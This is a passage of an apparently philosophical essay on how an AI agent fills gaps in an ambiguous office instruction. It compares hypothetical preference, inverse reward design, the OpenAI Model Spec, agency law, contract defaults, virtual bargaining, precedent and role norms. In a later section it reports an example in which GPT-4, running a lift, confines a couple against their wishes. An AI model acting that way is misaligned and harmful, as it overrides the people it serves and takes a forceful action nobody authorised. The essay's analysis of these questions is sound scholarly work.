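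Posner later compared the judge to a platoon commander whose attack has run into an unexpected enemy pillbox. The commander radios his superior to ask whether to attack it or go round, but the radio fails after the first word of the answer, "Go". Posner thought the commander should work out what his superior would have wanted from what he knows of the plan, and that it would be wrong to do nothing on the ground that the order was unclear.

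The example is persuasive partly because the superior had already decided on a complete order, and the officer is only missing the end of it. The manager in case C has no such order in mind. Posner accepted that reconstruction sometimes fails, either because the judge lacks the information or because the legislators never agreed on the essential points. He thought the judge should then choose the most reasonable result, but doing so no longer reconstructs what the legislators wanted.

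The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin was much more critical. He discussed a 1979 case in which the US Supreme Court had to decide whether an aluminium company could reserve half the places on a training programme for Black workers. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbade racial discrimination in employment, but Congress had said little about voluntary plans of this kind. Dworkin argued that there is often no single answer to what legislators would have decided about a question they didn't consider, because it depends on how the question came up. A senator in 1964 might have voted against an amendment that expressly allowed the plans, for fear of losing the whole bill, and also against one that expressly banned them.

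Dworkin also denied that judges can simply discover a legislature's intention. They have to decide whose states of mind count, which ones, and under what imagined conditions, and they have to justify these decisions on political grounds. The manager is one person, so the agent doesn't have to combine the intentions of several hundred people. But it still has to choose between the manager's views as they were and the views the manager would hold after reflection, and it can't settle that choice by learning more about the manager.

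### Inverse reward design

Computer scientists have a formal version of the argument from evidence. They often give a robot its goal as a *reward function*, a rule that scores whatever the robot does. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that the robot treat this function as evidence of what its designer wants. Today's agents take instructions in ordinary language, but the proposal is still the clearest statement of the idea.

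In their example, an engineer called Alice builds a robot to drive to a target. She expects dirt paths and grass lawns, so she rewards it for arriving quickly and for staying off the grass. Then the robot comes across lava, which Alice never thought about. Her reward function gives lava an arbitrary score, so a robot that takes the function literally may drive straight in.

Call the function Alice wrote the proxy, *p*, and the one that captures what she wants the true reward, *w*. *M* is the environment she had in mind. The main assumption is that Alice is likely to write a proxy to the extent that it leads to good results, by her true standard, in *M*:

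P(*p* | *w*, *M*) ∝ exp(β · *V*)

Here *V* is the average true reward that a robot would earn in *M* by pursuing *p*. The number β measures how good Alice is at designing rewards, and the sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The robot then uses Bayes' rule to reason backwards from the proxy to the true reward:

P(*w* | *p*, *M*) ∝ P(*w*) · exp(β · *V*) / *Z*(*w*)

P(*w*) is the prior, the probability the robot assigned to each possible true reward before it saw the proxy. *Z*(*w*) is the sum of exp(β · *V*) over all the proxies Alice could have written, and it keeps a reward from getting a high probability merely because it scores everything highly.

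Because *M* contains no lava, *V* and *Z* are the same whether Alice loves lava, hates it or doesn't care. The proxy therefore provides no evidence about how she feels about lava, and the robot should be exactly as uncertain about that as before. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to the way people take "some of the apples are red" to mean that not all are, because a speaker who meant "all" would have said so. Alice's silence about lava supports no such inference, since she wasn't choosing between a function that mentioned lava and one that didn't.

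Uncertainty alone won't keep the robot out of the lava, because a robot that maximises its expected reward uses the average of the candidate rewards and ignores how much they differ. So the researchers had it sample some candidates and choose the route with the best worst-case reward across them. In their simulations, the training maps were 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, and the test maps were 5 per cent lava. Robots that used this method entered the lava less often than robots that followed the proxy literally. Both did worse in a harder version, where a classifier trained only on the familiar terrain labelled each square first and could mistake lava for the target.

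Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged that the method can't work well unless the prior gives some weight to something close to the true reward. They also noted that a robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will avoid good things too, such as a giant pot of gold. They expected that asking the designer follow-up questions would be key to solving the problem.

Later work gave the system more evidence to reason from. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) has the designer write a separate reward function for each of several environments, and treats them all as observations of one true reward. This is easier for designers and gave better results overall, but it can't help with an environment that nobody thought to include. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) has the system ask the designer questions. It also states an assumption that is important here, that the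 designer implicitly knows the true reward.

The assumption is fair for lava. Alice would immediately say "keep out of it", because nobody who builds a robot wants it to melt. So lava, like the invoices in case A, was unforeseen but is not an open case. The manager, however, has no implicit view about the charity for the agent to infer.

### A calculation for the charity's account

To apply the method to case C, suppose the agent considers three hypotheses about what the manager mainly wants. All three imply the same action for every ordinary account. Under each, the agent should close the bankrupt stationery firm's account and leave the renamed supplier's alone. The manager is therefore equally likely to type "Close the supplier accounts we no longer use" under each hypothesis, say with probability 0.6.

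| What the manager mainly wants | Prior | Chance of typing the instruction | Prior × chance | Posterior | The charity's account |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No account that nobody at the company watches | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.5 | Close |
| No trouble for anyone who still orders | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.18 | 0.3 | Keep |
| Fewer yearly account fees | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.12 | 0.2 | Close |

The products add up to 0.60, and dividing each by that total gives back the priors. The agent concludes that there is a 70 per cent chance that the manager would want the account closed, which is what it thought before it read the instruction. A second agent that began with 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1 would reason equally well and conclude that there is a 70 per cent chance that the manager would want it kept. The two agents interpret the instruction in the same way but start with different beliefs about what managers want.

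The agent may also have other evidence about the manager. Suppose it finds that the manager once let a football club go on using a company account. If a manager who hates causing trouble would do this with probability 0.9, and the other two kinds with probability 0.3, the posteriors become about 0.31, 0.56 and 0.13, and keeping the account is now the better guess. Being able to use such evidence is a strength of the approach. But the agent has learned only about the manager, not about the instruction. If both sides know about the club and treat it as a precedent, it belongs to their common ground, and the case may not have been open. If the agent knows about the club only from the manager's private emails, it is acting on a preference that the manager never conveyed.

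The agent also needs to know how strongly the manager would care. Suppose closing the account is better than keeping it by 2 points if the manager wants every account watched and by 1 point if the manager wants lower fees, but worse by 6 points if the manager wants no trouble. The expected value of closing is 0.5 × 2 + 0.2 × 1 − 0.3 × 6 = −0.6, so the agent should keep the account open even though it thinks the manager would probably say "close it". Ordinary accounts provide no evidence about these point values either.

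If the agent plans for the worst case, its decision depends on which option it counts as zero under every hypothesis. If that option is keeping the account, the worst result of closing it is −6, so the agent keeps it. If that option is closing the account, the worst result of keeping it is −2, so the agent closes it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues noticed this problem in their own method and tried several reference points. In their tests, the robot did best when it compared each route with what it would have met in training. For an office agent, it seems sensible to count leaving things alone as zero, because closing an account is easier than restoring it. But that reason for caution would apply whatever the manager wanted.

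### Whether there is an answer to find

The calculation assumes that the manager has had one of the three priorities all along and that the agent doesn't know which. But the manager may have had none of them, like Hart's council before it considered the toy car. In that case, the 70 per cent would not describe any fact about what the manager wants.

A defender can reply that people have dispositions about things they have never considered. A man who has hated liver all his life would turn down a liver pâté he has never heard of, and his wife can say so with confidence. This is right, and it shows that the objection doesn't apply to every unforeseen case. But his answer is easy to predict because it hardly depends on how she asks. For the charity, the agent could put the question in two ways:

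- "The food bank has been ordering through one of our old accounts. Shall I cut it off?"
- "Somebody outside the company is placing orders in our name. Shall I close the account?"

Both are true, and the same manager might well say no to the first and yes to the second. An agent that only imagines asking also chooses the wording, and therefore the answer. Carlsmith, in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, describes the same problem for highly capable AI systems that actually ask. Such a system might be able to tell that people's answer would depend on how it presented the question, so choosing a presentation already raises the issue of manipulation.

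The defender might let hypothetical preference decide only when every fair way of asking gives the same answer. This restriction is sensible and still covers a good deal. For example, no plausible version of the manager would want the agent to get rid of the food bank by accusing it of theft. But anyone who knows the background could have predicted that answer, so the manager's communicated intent already ruled out the accusation. The restriction also leaves out case C, the kind of case the view was supposed to handle.

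### Checking the answer, before and after

Suppose the agent closes the account and defends itself by saying the manager would have wanted this. An auditor who has the instruction and the shared background can't tell whether that is true. He could make his own estimate, but he might start from different priors, and if the case is open, the shared evidence won't make the two estimates agree.

Claims about what would have happened can be checked to some extent, as courts do when they ask whether a patient would have refused an operation if the surgeon had explained the risks. But the patient can testify and the court has to reach some decision about compensation, whereas the agent is claiming permission to act. It seems reasonable to ask the agent for better evidence before acting than a court can expect afterwards.

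Claims about intention are also easy to make up afterwards. In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (November 2026) uses this point to argue against the whole idea of aligning AI with human intentions. An intention might be an explicit instruction, a broader goal, an expected consequence or an outcome the user would have endorsed. Unless people specify which of these they mean independently of the outcome, they can call almost any harmful result "unintended". Großmann imagines an AI system that invented the Transformer, the design behind modern language models, in the year 2000. Judged by the intentions and knowledge of the time, the system would have done what people wanted. If Transformers later did severe harm to society, someone judging only by results would have to call the system misaligned.

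Großmann's remedy comes from negligence law, which judges an action by what people could know beforehand. Even under that standard, people find it hard to ignore hindsight. Großmann cites a 1995 experiment by Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski in which people considered whether a city should take precautions against a flood. Three quarters of those who judged in advance thought a flood was too unlikely to justify the expense. A majority of those who were told that a flood had happened thought the city had been negligent.

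Of the four versions, later approval suffers most from this, because it makes the outcome part of the standard. The others can partly avoid the problem if the agent writes down its estimate and reasons before it acts. An auditor could then see that the agent hadn't invented its excuse afterward, and the manager couldn't blame it for missing facts that nobody had at the time. This is good practice, but the record establishes only what the agent guessed. In the invoice case, an auditor can compare that guess with limits the manager had already communicated, but in the charity case the manager had set no relevant limit.

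### Wishes nobody conveyed

If what the giver would have wanted decided every case, the agent should have spared the firm run by the manager's old friend. A defender can avoid this result by applying the view only to cases the instruction leaves open, since the instruction does settle what to do about the friend's firm.

But when an instruction leaves a case open, wishes the giver never conveyed become relevant again as evidence of what the giver would have wanted. Suppose the head of the food bank once beat the manager in a local election, and the manager's private messages show lingering resentment. An agent that reads them may correctly predict that the manager would have been delighted to close the account if told about it. If the agent acts on that prediction, the manager benefits from a spiteful decision without having made it.

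The defender could say that a manager who had reflected properly would set the grudge aside. Perhaps so, but we seem to be choosing the reflective manager *because* we think spite is a bad reason. If so, we are filling the gap with a standard of decent conduct, and the manager's preferences are a roundabout way of stating it.

### Questions that nobody has answered

Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself here, argues that people can care a great deal about how an AI extends human concepts to new situations, even if no extension is objectively correct. AI systems will have to apply concepts such as honesty to decisions very unlike those people are used to, and Carlsmith thinks it plausible that many of these concepts have no objectively correct extension. For example, different ways of refining our existing moral practices may give different verdicts on whether scientists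 may use pigs in medical experiments. We might want an AI to reason about this as we would, simply because that way of reasoning is ours.

If this is right, a gap in the manager's preferences doesn't justify ignoring what the manager cares about. The agent could still complete the instruction in a way that fits those concerns, as a pupil might finish a dead composer's symphony. Nobody believes that the missing bars existed, yet some endings would clearly be wrong for the piece.

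According to Carlsmith, an AI may be unable to ask for help because people may not understand the question, there may be no time, or explaining the question may itself influence the answer. Somebody or something then has to extend the concept, and it would be odd to prefer an AI that didn't try to do so in a way people would endorse.

This is a strong argument that AI systems need good judgement about unfamiliar cases. It gives weaker support to using hypothetical preference to settle what an instruction requires. Carlsmith mostly has in mind ways of reasoning that people share, or could come to endorse on reflection, rather than what one manager wanted on a particular morning. His reasons for not asking also hardly apply to case C, since the manager could understand the question and answer it within a minute. He acknowledges that AI systems that are unsure how to handle a philosophical issue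 may often be able to just ask us.

Carlsmith adds that unclear cases often matter less. If you value life and come across a self-replicating pattern in a computer simulation, the question of whether it is alive may have no answer, but the features that make its status unclear also give you less reason to care. This applies only partly to the charity. Nobody needs to care whether its orders count as the company's "use" of the account, but the food bank's customers care whether the deliveries arrive.

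### OpenAI's Model Spec

Companies that build AI agents have to take a position on how to fill these gaps. In October 2026 OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public document describing how it wants its models to behave, and made faithfulness to human intent the document's foundation. Under the revised Spec, models should serve what people value, and instructions are ordinarily the clearest signal of that. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't explicitly address.

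According to the OpenAI Model Spec, as quoted in Zvi's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, a model that follows instructions only literally fails in exactly the cases its users didn't fully anticipate, while one that privately decides what somebody "really" wants substitutes its own judgement for theirs. The model may point out that a user could regret sending an angry email, but it can't treat its prediction of the user's choice, however confident, as the choice itself.

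The Spec's examples show how far the model may act on a prediction of what the user wants. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports one in which a user wants help comparing job offers. The model may consider that the user once mentioned wanting predictable hours, as long as it states this assumption and lets the user correct it. In another, a user asks for a chicken pad Thai, and the model finds a mention of a severe peanut allergy in an old order confirmation. It should raise the allergy with the user before ordering. It shouldn't silently add a note to the restaurant, even though the user would almost certainly want one.

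OpenAI is stricter once the user has agreed to limits. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes a model with a $4,000 budget and twenty-four hours to book a business trip to London. The model must not exceed either limit, even if doing so would serve the user's interests, so OpenAI ranks what the user authorised above what the user would have wanted.

OpenAI says its models don't yet fully reflect the Spec, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Zvi complains that in many of the new examples several principles support the same answer, so the examples don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. That seems fair for the kind of difficulty at issue here, since the user with the allergy already wants to avoid peanuts and the traveller has already set a budget. A harder example would have a user with no view,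 a third party who stands to lose something, and an agent that can predict with 70 per cent confidence what the user would say.

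## Filling the gap with public standards and default rules

If neither the manager's instruction nor the manager's wishes settle what to do about the charity, the agent could turn to a standard that other people maintain. The law often does this. Suppose two American businesses agree on a sale of timber and forget to set a price. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, the sales law that nearly every state has adopted, the buyer usually owes a reasonable price. An outsider can estimate that price from other timber sales without knowing what either business had in mind.

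A public standard might avoid the main weakness of hypothetical preference, which is that a third party can't check it. The agent could look for one in agency or contract law, the psychology of bargaining, earlier decisions, or the norms of a job.

### The reasonable agent

Agency law governs people who act for someone else, called the principal, such as an employee who buys supplies for a company. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006) summarises the American rules, and courts often follow it although it isn't a statute. It defines agency as a relationship between persons, so software doesn't clearly qualify as an agent, but we can still use its standards to judge what software does.

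Open Casebook's *Agency* (2025) reprints section 2.02, which covers the limits of an agent's authority. An agent may do what the principal's "manifestations" (words and conduct) designate or imply. It may also do whatever is necessary or incidental to the principal's objectives, as the agent reasonably understands them when deciding how to act. The section then defines a reasonable understanding:

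1. If the agent knows what the principal means by the manifestations, the agent's interpretation should reflect that meaning.
2. If not, the agent should interpret them as a reasonable person in its position would. That person would consider the context, including the circumstances of which the agent has notice and the agent's duty of loyalty to the principal.
3. The agent's view of the objectives should fit the manifestations and what a reasonable person in its position would infer from the circumstances.

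The first rule covers a manager who types "supplier" but means "customer", as long as the agent knows about the slip. It doesn't protect the old friend's firm, because the manager's fondness for it wasn't part of what they meant by "accounts we no longer use".

An example from Open Casebook shows how the standard limits an agent. Paul hires Adam to buy first editions of some gaming books, which lets Adam sign a purchase agreement for him. The seller is Paul's enemy from school, who has added a clause sending any claims about the old bullying to arbitration. Adam has no authority to agree to that clause, because nobody would reasonably take a request to buy books as permission to give up an unrelated right to a trial. In 2018 a court reached a similar result about a tax and estate-planning lawyer who had signed an arbitration agreement in a hospital admission form.

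In case C, the agent knows of no meaning that covers the charity, so the second rule applies. A reasonable person in its position would know that goods arrive every month and that closing the account today would gain the company little. That person would have good reason to doubt that the manager had authorised the closure, and would also see that they had no authority to promise the charity another year of deliveries in the company's name. An auditor could check the agent's logs to see what it knew, and ask experienced purchasing staff how they would have read the instruction.

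The staff might disagree, though, and two incompatible interpretations can both be reasonable. This is less of a problem for a court, which may only need to decide whether to blame an agent for what it did. An agent deciding what to do can use the standard to rule out some actions, but may still have several left.

### Defaults for the majority and defaults that make people speak

Contract law fills many gaps with *default rules*, which apply when the parties have not settled an issue themselves. The parties can usually replace a default with a term of their own.

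In *Filling Gaps in Incomplete Contracts* (1989), Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner distinguished two ways of choosing defaults. Lawmakers can choose the term most parties would have wanted, which saves them from having to write it down. Or they can choose a *penalty default*, a term at least one party would dislike, to give that party a reason to say what it wants instead.

Ayres and Gertner illustrated penalty defaults with the quantity of goods in a sale. A court will supply a missing price, but if the contract doesn't state a quantity, the court generally won't enforce it, as if the parties had agreed to sell nothing. Hardly anyone wants that result, but the parties can state a quantity much more easily than a court can work one out later.

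In the 1854 English case *Hadley v Baxendale*, a mill stood idle because a carrier was late delivering its broken crankshaft for replacement, and the court refused to make the carrier pay the lost profits. The owners knew what a delay would cost and the carrier did not, so the rule gives people in the owners' position a reason to tell the carrier in advance.

For case C, a majority default would depend on what most managers would want if they learned that a food bank was ordering through an old account. Most would probably want the food bank to have some warning. Researchers could test this by asking a few hundred managers, whereas nobody can test a prediction about what one manager would have said that morning. The answers would still depend on how the researchers described the food bank, and the majority might be small. In a case like the guide dog in the restaurant, which divided people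 almost evenly, about half of them would disagree with either default.

A penalty default might require the agent to leave alone any account with recent orders unless the manager lists it by name. A manager who wanted a thorough clean-up would then have to give more detail. But no penalty can make people mention something that has never occurred to them. A penalty would work better on people who know about the arrangement, such as the food bank and the employee who gave it the login. They would have a reason to come forward if the company announced that it would close every account without a registered user.

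In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), Dylan Hadfield-Menell and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield argued that a robot's reward function is incomplete for reasons similar to those economists had long given for incomplete contracts. The people writing a contract can't foresee everything, and some terms are too hard to describe or to prove in court.

They considered a robot that earns rewards for carrying boxes across a room, with a vase in its path that the reward function doesn't mention. A human worker with an equally incomplete contract would walk round the vase, because law and custom add many implied terms to the contract. They concluded that AI systems would need some way to draw on the same norms. Current language models have learned that people don't want their vases broken. But nearly everyone agrees about the vase, as they do about the invoices in case A. There is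 much less custom about charities that borrow accounts.

### What the parties would agree to

*When rules are over-ruled* (Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2024) studied another way of handling cases that a rule didn't anticipate. In *virtual bargaining*, a person imagines what everyone affected would agree to if they could talk, and acts on that agreement.

Psychologists first used the idea to explain how people coordinate without communicating. Suppose two players each choose A or B. If both choose A, the first gets 10 and the second gets 9. If both choose B, the first gets 1 and the second gets 11. If they choose differently, both get nothing. Either matching pair is stable, because neither player gains by switching alone. The second player would rather both chose B, but can see that the first would never agree to it, so both choose A.

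Levine and colleagues applied this idea to breaking rules. Suppose employees must send their supervisor a progress report by five o'clock every Friday. An employee who has spent all Friday helping the supervisor with an emergency can probably send it late, since the supervisor would agree, but an employee whose supervisor has complained about slow work probably can't. If the employee can't tell whether the supervisor would agree, it is unclear whether breaking the rule is acceptable.

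To test the theory, Levine and colleagues used fantastical stories, so that participants couldn't rely on cases they had judged before. In one, a stranger offers a man called Hank $1 million to paint his neighbour's house blue. Someone who judged only by rules about other people's property would condemn painting the house whatever the sum, while someone who judged only by outcomes would add up the gains and losses. The researchers found patterns in participants' judgements that neither approach could explain, and concluded that people sometimes use virtual bargaining. The participants were judging whether someone may break a familiar rule, not filling gaps in an unclear instruction, so the evidence bears only indirectly on case C.

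In case C, the imagined bargain would be between the company and the food bank. The food bank's interests count in their own right, whereas under hypothetical preference they count only if the manager would have cared about them.

Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, suggest a way to define the ideal bargain, using a formula from the mathematician John Nash. The parties choose the arrangement *x* with the largest product of gains:

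∏ Δ*u*ᵢ(*x*)

Here Δ*u*ᵢ(*x*) is how much party *i* gains from *x* compared with what would happen without an agreement. Suppose that without an agreement the company would close the account today. The numbers in the table are invented.

| Arrangement | Company's gain | Food bank's gain | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the account open indefinitely | −1 | 8 | None, since the company would refuse |
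| Leave it open for two months while the food bank opens its own | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| Leave it open in return for a large deposit | 2 | 2 | 4 |

The two-month arrangement is the best option. Suppose instead that the account would stay open without an agreement. Compared with that, the food bank loses 2 from the two-month arrangement, 6 from the deposit and 8 from immediate closure. It would refuse all three, so the account would stay open.

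The right starting point depends on whether the food bank has any claim to keep using the account. The formula can't settle that question, which is nearly the same one the agent was trying to answer.

An auditor could check the agent's arithmetic and its list of parties, but the gains are guesses about what people want. People who imagine both sides of a negotiation also tend to favor their own. A written exchange of reasons may be easier to check than a table of gains. *A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making* (2026) proposes modeling virtual bargaining this way, following the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's view that an action is permissible if it would be justified by principles that nobody could reasonably reject. The agent might write that the company could be liable for unpaid bills and that the food bank needs time to find another supplier. The auditor could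 then judge whether these are good reasons, although people may disagree about which objections are reasonable.

Bargaining also takes effort, even in the imagination. Levine and colleagues therefore suggest that AI systems choose among several methods, from bringing people together to negotiate, through simulating a negotiation, to applying an existing precedent or rule. The system would pick the method *m* with the highest expected value of

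∏ Δ*u*ᵢ(*x*ₘ) − *C*(*m*, *x*ₘ)

where *x*ₘ is the arrangement that the method leads to and *C* is the cost of using it. The formula needs some care with units. If we measured everyone's gains in units half as large, the product for two parties would quadruple while the cost would only double, and the system might choose a different method. The general idea is still useful. Simulating a negotiation saves little in case C, because the manager and the food bank could both answer a message that day.

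### Precedent and analogy

Following an earlier decision usually takes less effort than imagining a negotiation. Caputo (2024), in *Rules, Cases, and Reasoning*, argues that precedents are how law makes open-textured rules workable. One court decides a dispute about a phrase, and the next court compares its own dispute with that one. After enough decisions, most new disputes resemble earlier ones. If courts had let bicycles into the park and kept mopeds out, for example, an electric bicycle would raise a fairly narrow question.

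Caputo also draws on the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's idea of "incompletely theorized agreements", in which people agree about a particular case while disagreeing about the principles behind it. One director might want to give the food bank notice out of kindness and another to avoid bad publicity, but both would accept the decision as a guide for next time.

Suppose the company once found a school ordering paper through one of its accounts and gave the school a month to make other arrangements. The agent could treat the food bank the same way. An auditor could look up the earlier decision and argue about whether the two cases are alike. For instance, the food bank might deserve more than a month because its customers may depend on a particular delivery, while the school could buy paper anywhere.

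A precedent can apply even to a manager who has never heard of it, if the company expects its staff to follow past decisions. Courts work this way, and judges sometimes have to follow decisions they think were wrong.

In *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, Caputo (2026) compares judges with language models. Judges extend the pattern of earlier decisions to new cases, much as models extend patterns in their training data to new prompts, for example by completing "Once upon a" with "time". Sometimes several ways of extending a pattern fit equally well. Judges then turn to considerations such as justice and policy, and AI developers try to give models principles for a similar reason.

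The comparison is weaker when someone wants to check the reasoning. A court cites the decisions it relied on and gives its reasons, so others can examine both. A model generally can't identify the training texts that led it to close an account. An auditor therefore needs written decisions that the agent consulted, such as the company's letter to the school.

In the 2024 paper, Caputo suggested creating cases in advance. When people help choose principles for a model, another model could generate examples of each principle in use, and people could say which examples match their understanding of it. Caputo admitted that a model may mostly produce examples close to a word's core meaning. The examples would include case C only if the model had generated one in which an outsider orders through a company's abandoned account.

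### The norms of a job

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that AI systems should follow the norms of their social roles instead of anyone's preferences. A system with a narrow job would follow that job's norms, and a general-purpose assistant would follow an ideal of what a good assistant does. The people affected should negotiate these norms, which could differ between systems.

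One of their reasons applies to the charity's case. AI researchers often assume, as in inverse reward design, that a person's preferences rank all the options. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that people may have no ranking between two options, and that people construct their preferences from their reasons and values. If so, it is normal for a manager to have no view about the food bank, and the agent isn't missing any data.

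What people prefer overall can differ from what they think a norm requires. A manager who resents the head of a food bank over an old election may want its account closed and still agree that a good purchasing assistant gives notice before stopping deliveries. The assistant can follow that norm without imagining what a kinder manager would want.

An auditor could learn the norms of purchasing from training manuals and from people who do the job. But an agent may have more than one role. The manager's agent could be doing the jobs of both a purchasing clerk, who would probably call the food bank, and a security officer, who might close the account at once because an outsider has a working login. "General-purpose assistant" is also a new role with few settled norms, and the companies that sell assistants have written many of them so far. Role norms help most when the agent is doing a job that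 people already know how to do well.

### Whether AI judges agree

A standard is less public when competent judges often disagree about how it applies to the same facts. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) tested how often AI judges disagree. They took 56 principles from the constitution Anthropic wrote to guide its Claude models and reworded them as rules. Five open models then judged whether the replies in 1,000 real chatbot conversations complied with each rule.

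For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For two of those rules, this happened in more than 85 per cent of conversations. One required a reply to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", and the other required it to recognise a right to equality and fair treatment.

These figures may overstate the disagreement, because one dissenter among five models was enough for a conversation to count. If each model independently departed from the usual answer only 13 per cent of the time, about half the conversations would have a dissenter. Some of the rules were also very vague, and many probably had little to do with the conversation. A model has little basis for deciding whether advice about a spreadsheet indicates a desire for humanity's benefit. But He and colleagues drew the conversations at random, so ordinary cases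 were enough to produce disagreement.

He and colleagues also tested whether the models would agree more if they all used the same method of interpretation. They chose the five rules that had caused the most disagreement, along with 5,000 conversations and twelve methods based on legal practice. One method was to read a rule narrowly, by its text, and another was to read it broadly, by its purpose. They measured disagreement by entropy:

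*D* = −Σ *P*(*y*) log *P*(*y*)

*P*(*y*) is the share of judges who gave the answer *y*. If all five agree, *D* is zero. With base-2 logarithms, a four-to-one split gives about 0.72 and a three-to-two split about 0.97.

For all five rules, disagreement was at or near its highest when the models had no method to follow. Many methods reduced disagreement about a rule against making unsupported assumptions about the user, but only a few did so for the rule about humanity's benefit. Without a method, the models tended to read the rules broadly, though most of them read some rules narrowly, including one against offending non-western cultural traditions.

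The judges were models from 2024 and 2025, and stronger models might agree more often. But agreement wouldn't show that they were right, because five judges who answered "no" to everything would have an entropy of zero.

The method of interpretation can also decide a case by itself. An agent that reads the manager's instruction narrowly might close the charity's account because nobody at the company orders through it, while one that reads it broadly might keep the account because somebody still depends on it. If the company chooses the method in advance, an auditor can check whether the agent followed it, whereas an agent that chooses for itself could pick whichever method supports what it already wanted to do.

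### Objections to public standards

A public standard may impose something that the person who gave the instruction would reject. Suppose the manager works for a defence contractor and regards any outside login as a security breach. A general default of two months' notice would let the breach continue for two months. The company could write a different default, but only if someone foresaw the problem.

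Some standards can adapt to the instruction-giver's circumstances. A reasonable person in the agent's position would know that the company is a defence contractor and would take security more seriously. But the more facts about one giver a standard includes, the harder it is for an outsider to apply. If it also included the manager's private views, it would be no different from hypothetical preference.

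Public standards also depend on value judgements. Somebody has to decide what is reasonable, where a bargain starts, which precedents are similar and what makes a good assistant. In an example from He and colleagues, GPT-4 operated a lift under Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to let humans come to harm. A couple who seemed unaware of a lockdown during a deadly epidemic wanted to go down to the lobby, and GPT-4 locked them in the lift for their own safety. It released them later, reasoning that keeping them there might now do more harm than good. The laws don't specify how to weigh confinement against infection, so GPT-4 had to judge that itself.

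This objection is right, but every way of completing the manager's instruction requires a value judgement. With a public standard, the manager and others can at least criticise that judgement before an agent acts on it. The food bank, for example, could object to a published rule about outside users but not to an agent's private estimate of the manager's mood.

Another objection is that an agent following a public standard is no longer following the giver's instruction. Contract theorists have faced the same problem. Charles Fried argued that contracts bind people because they are promises. But Barnett reports in *Contract Is Not Promise; Contract Is Consent* that Fried admitted this principle can't justify most of the rules courts use to fill gaps, since the parties never promised anything about the matters those rules cover.

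If the agent gives the food bank two months because of a company rule, it seems best to accept that it is obeying the rule and not the sentence the manager typed. It should tell the manager this, for example by writing "Your instruction didn't cover this account, so I followed the policy on outside users." If it wrote only "I closed the unused accounts as you asked", the manager might not realise that anyone had made a further decision.

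### When silence counts as adopting a default

A defender of default rules can reply that instruction-givers tacitly adopt them. Barnett thinks contracts bind people because they consent to be legally bound. Someone who gives that consent knows that the law will fill any gaps, even without knowing exactly how. Similarly, a client who hires a surveyor and says nothing about methods presumably accepts the usual practice of surveyors.

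The reply is most convincing when the giver knows the default, could easily have overridden it and expects the agent to follow it. Suppose the manager and the agent both know that the company's purchasing manual requires a month's notice before anyone closes an account with recent orders. If the manager types the instruction without mentioning the manual, this communicates that the usual rule applies. But then the rule is part of their common ground, so the charity's case was never open. Tacit adoption mostly reduces the number of cases that are open to begin with.

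The reply fails if the giver has never heard of the default or had no practical way to choose something else. People seldom read the terms that come with software, so a manager who subscribes to an AI agent has not adopted every rule its maker published. The default may also be unclear. If the manual protected only "accounts in use by the company", the agent would still face the same question about the charity. And even if the manager knowingly accepted a default, the food bank didn't, so the default can't bind it by consent.

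Many instruction-givers know that an agent must have some defaults but don't know what they are. Their silence gives the agent some justification for following defaults that its users would expect, such as giving notice before it stops a delivery, but not for following one that moves a company's orders to an online shop owned by the agent's maker.

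## Leaving the decision to the giver by stopping, waiting or asking

Hypothetical preferences, default rules and imagined bargains can all fill the gap in the manager's instruction, but the agent could also leave it unfilled. On this view, the manager gave the agent no authority to close the charity's account because the manager communicated nothing about it, so the account should stay as it is until somebody with authority decides.

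### Silence as a limit of authority

Frank Easterbrook, a law professor who later became a US federal judge, defended a similar view of legislation in *Statutes' Domains* (1983). He wanted judges to ask whether a statute covers a case at all before asking their usual question of what it means for that case. He would apply a statute only to cases its makers had anticipated and expressly resolved, unless they had plainly given courts the power to develop the law. In other cases, the judge would disregard the statute and turn to whatever other law applies.

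Like Dworkin, Easterbrook doubted that judges can reconstruct how legislators would have voted on a question they hadn't addressed. But he also thought that judges shouldn't fill the gap even if they knew for certain what the legislature would have done. A legislature has limited time and makes law only on the questions it takes up. The manager likewise has the power to close the charity's account and hasn't used it, however well the agent can predict what the manager would do.

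Easterbrook's definition of a domain is too narrow for instructions. If the manager's instruction covered only the accounts the manager had in mind, the agent couldn't close the account of the bankrupt stationery firm that the manager had forgotten. An instruction's domain should extend as far as the giver's communicated intent.

With that change, the view explains why the agent needs authority to close the account but not to leave it open. The agent acts only with powers the company has lent it. The rule also works as a penalty default, since a manager who wants more done has a reason to give more detailed instructions.

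### Stopping partway through a task

Stopping halfway through a task is also an action. Suppose the agent closes an account by blocking new orders, then settling the balance, then deleting the login, and it notices the charity's orders only after the first step. If it stops there, the food bank gets no delivery on Thursday. Lifting the block would come closest to never having touched the account, but the manager never mentioned that either.

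Other tasks have no neutral way to stop. If the manager had typed "Renew the weekly orders we still use", an agent that did not renew the charity's order would have cut off its food.

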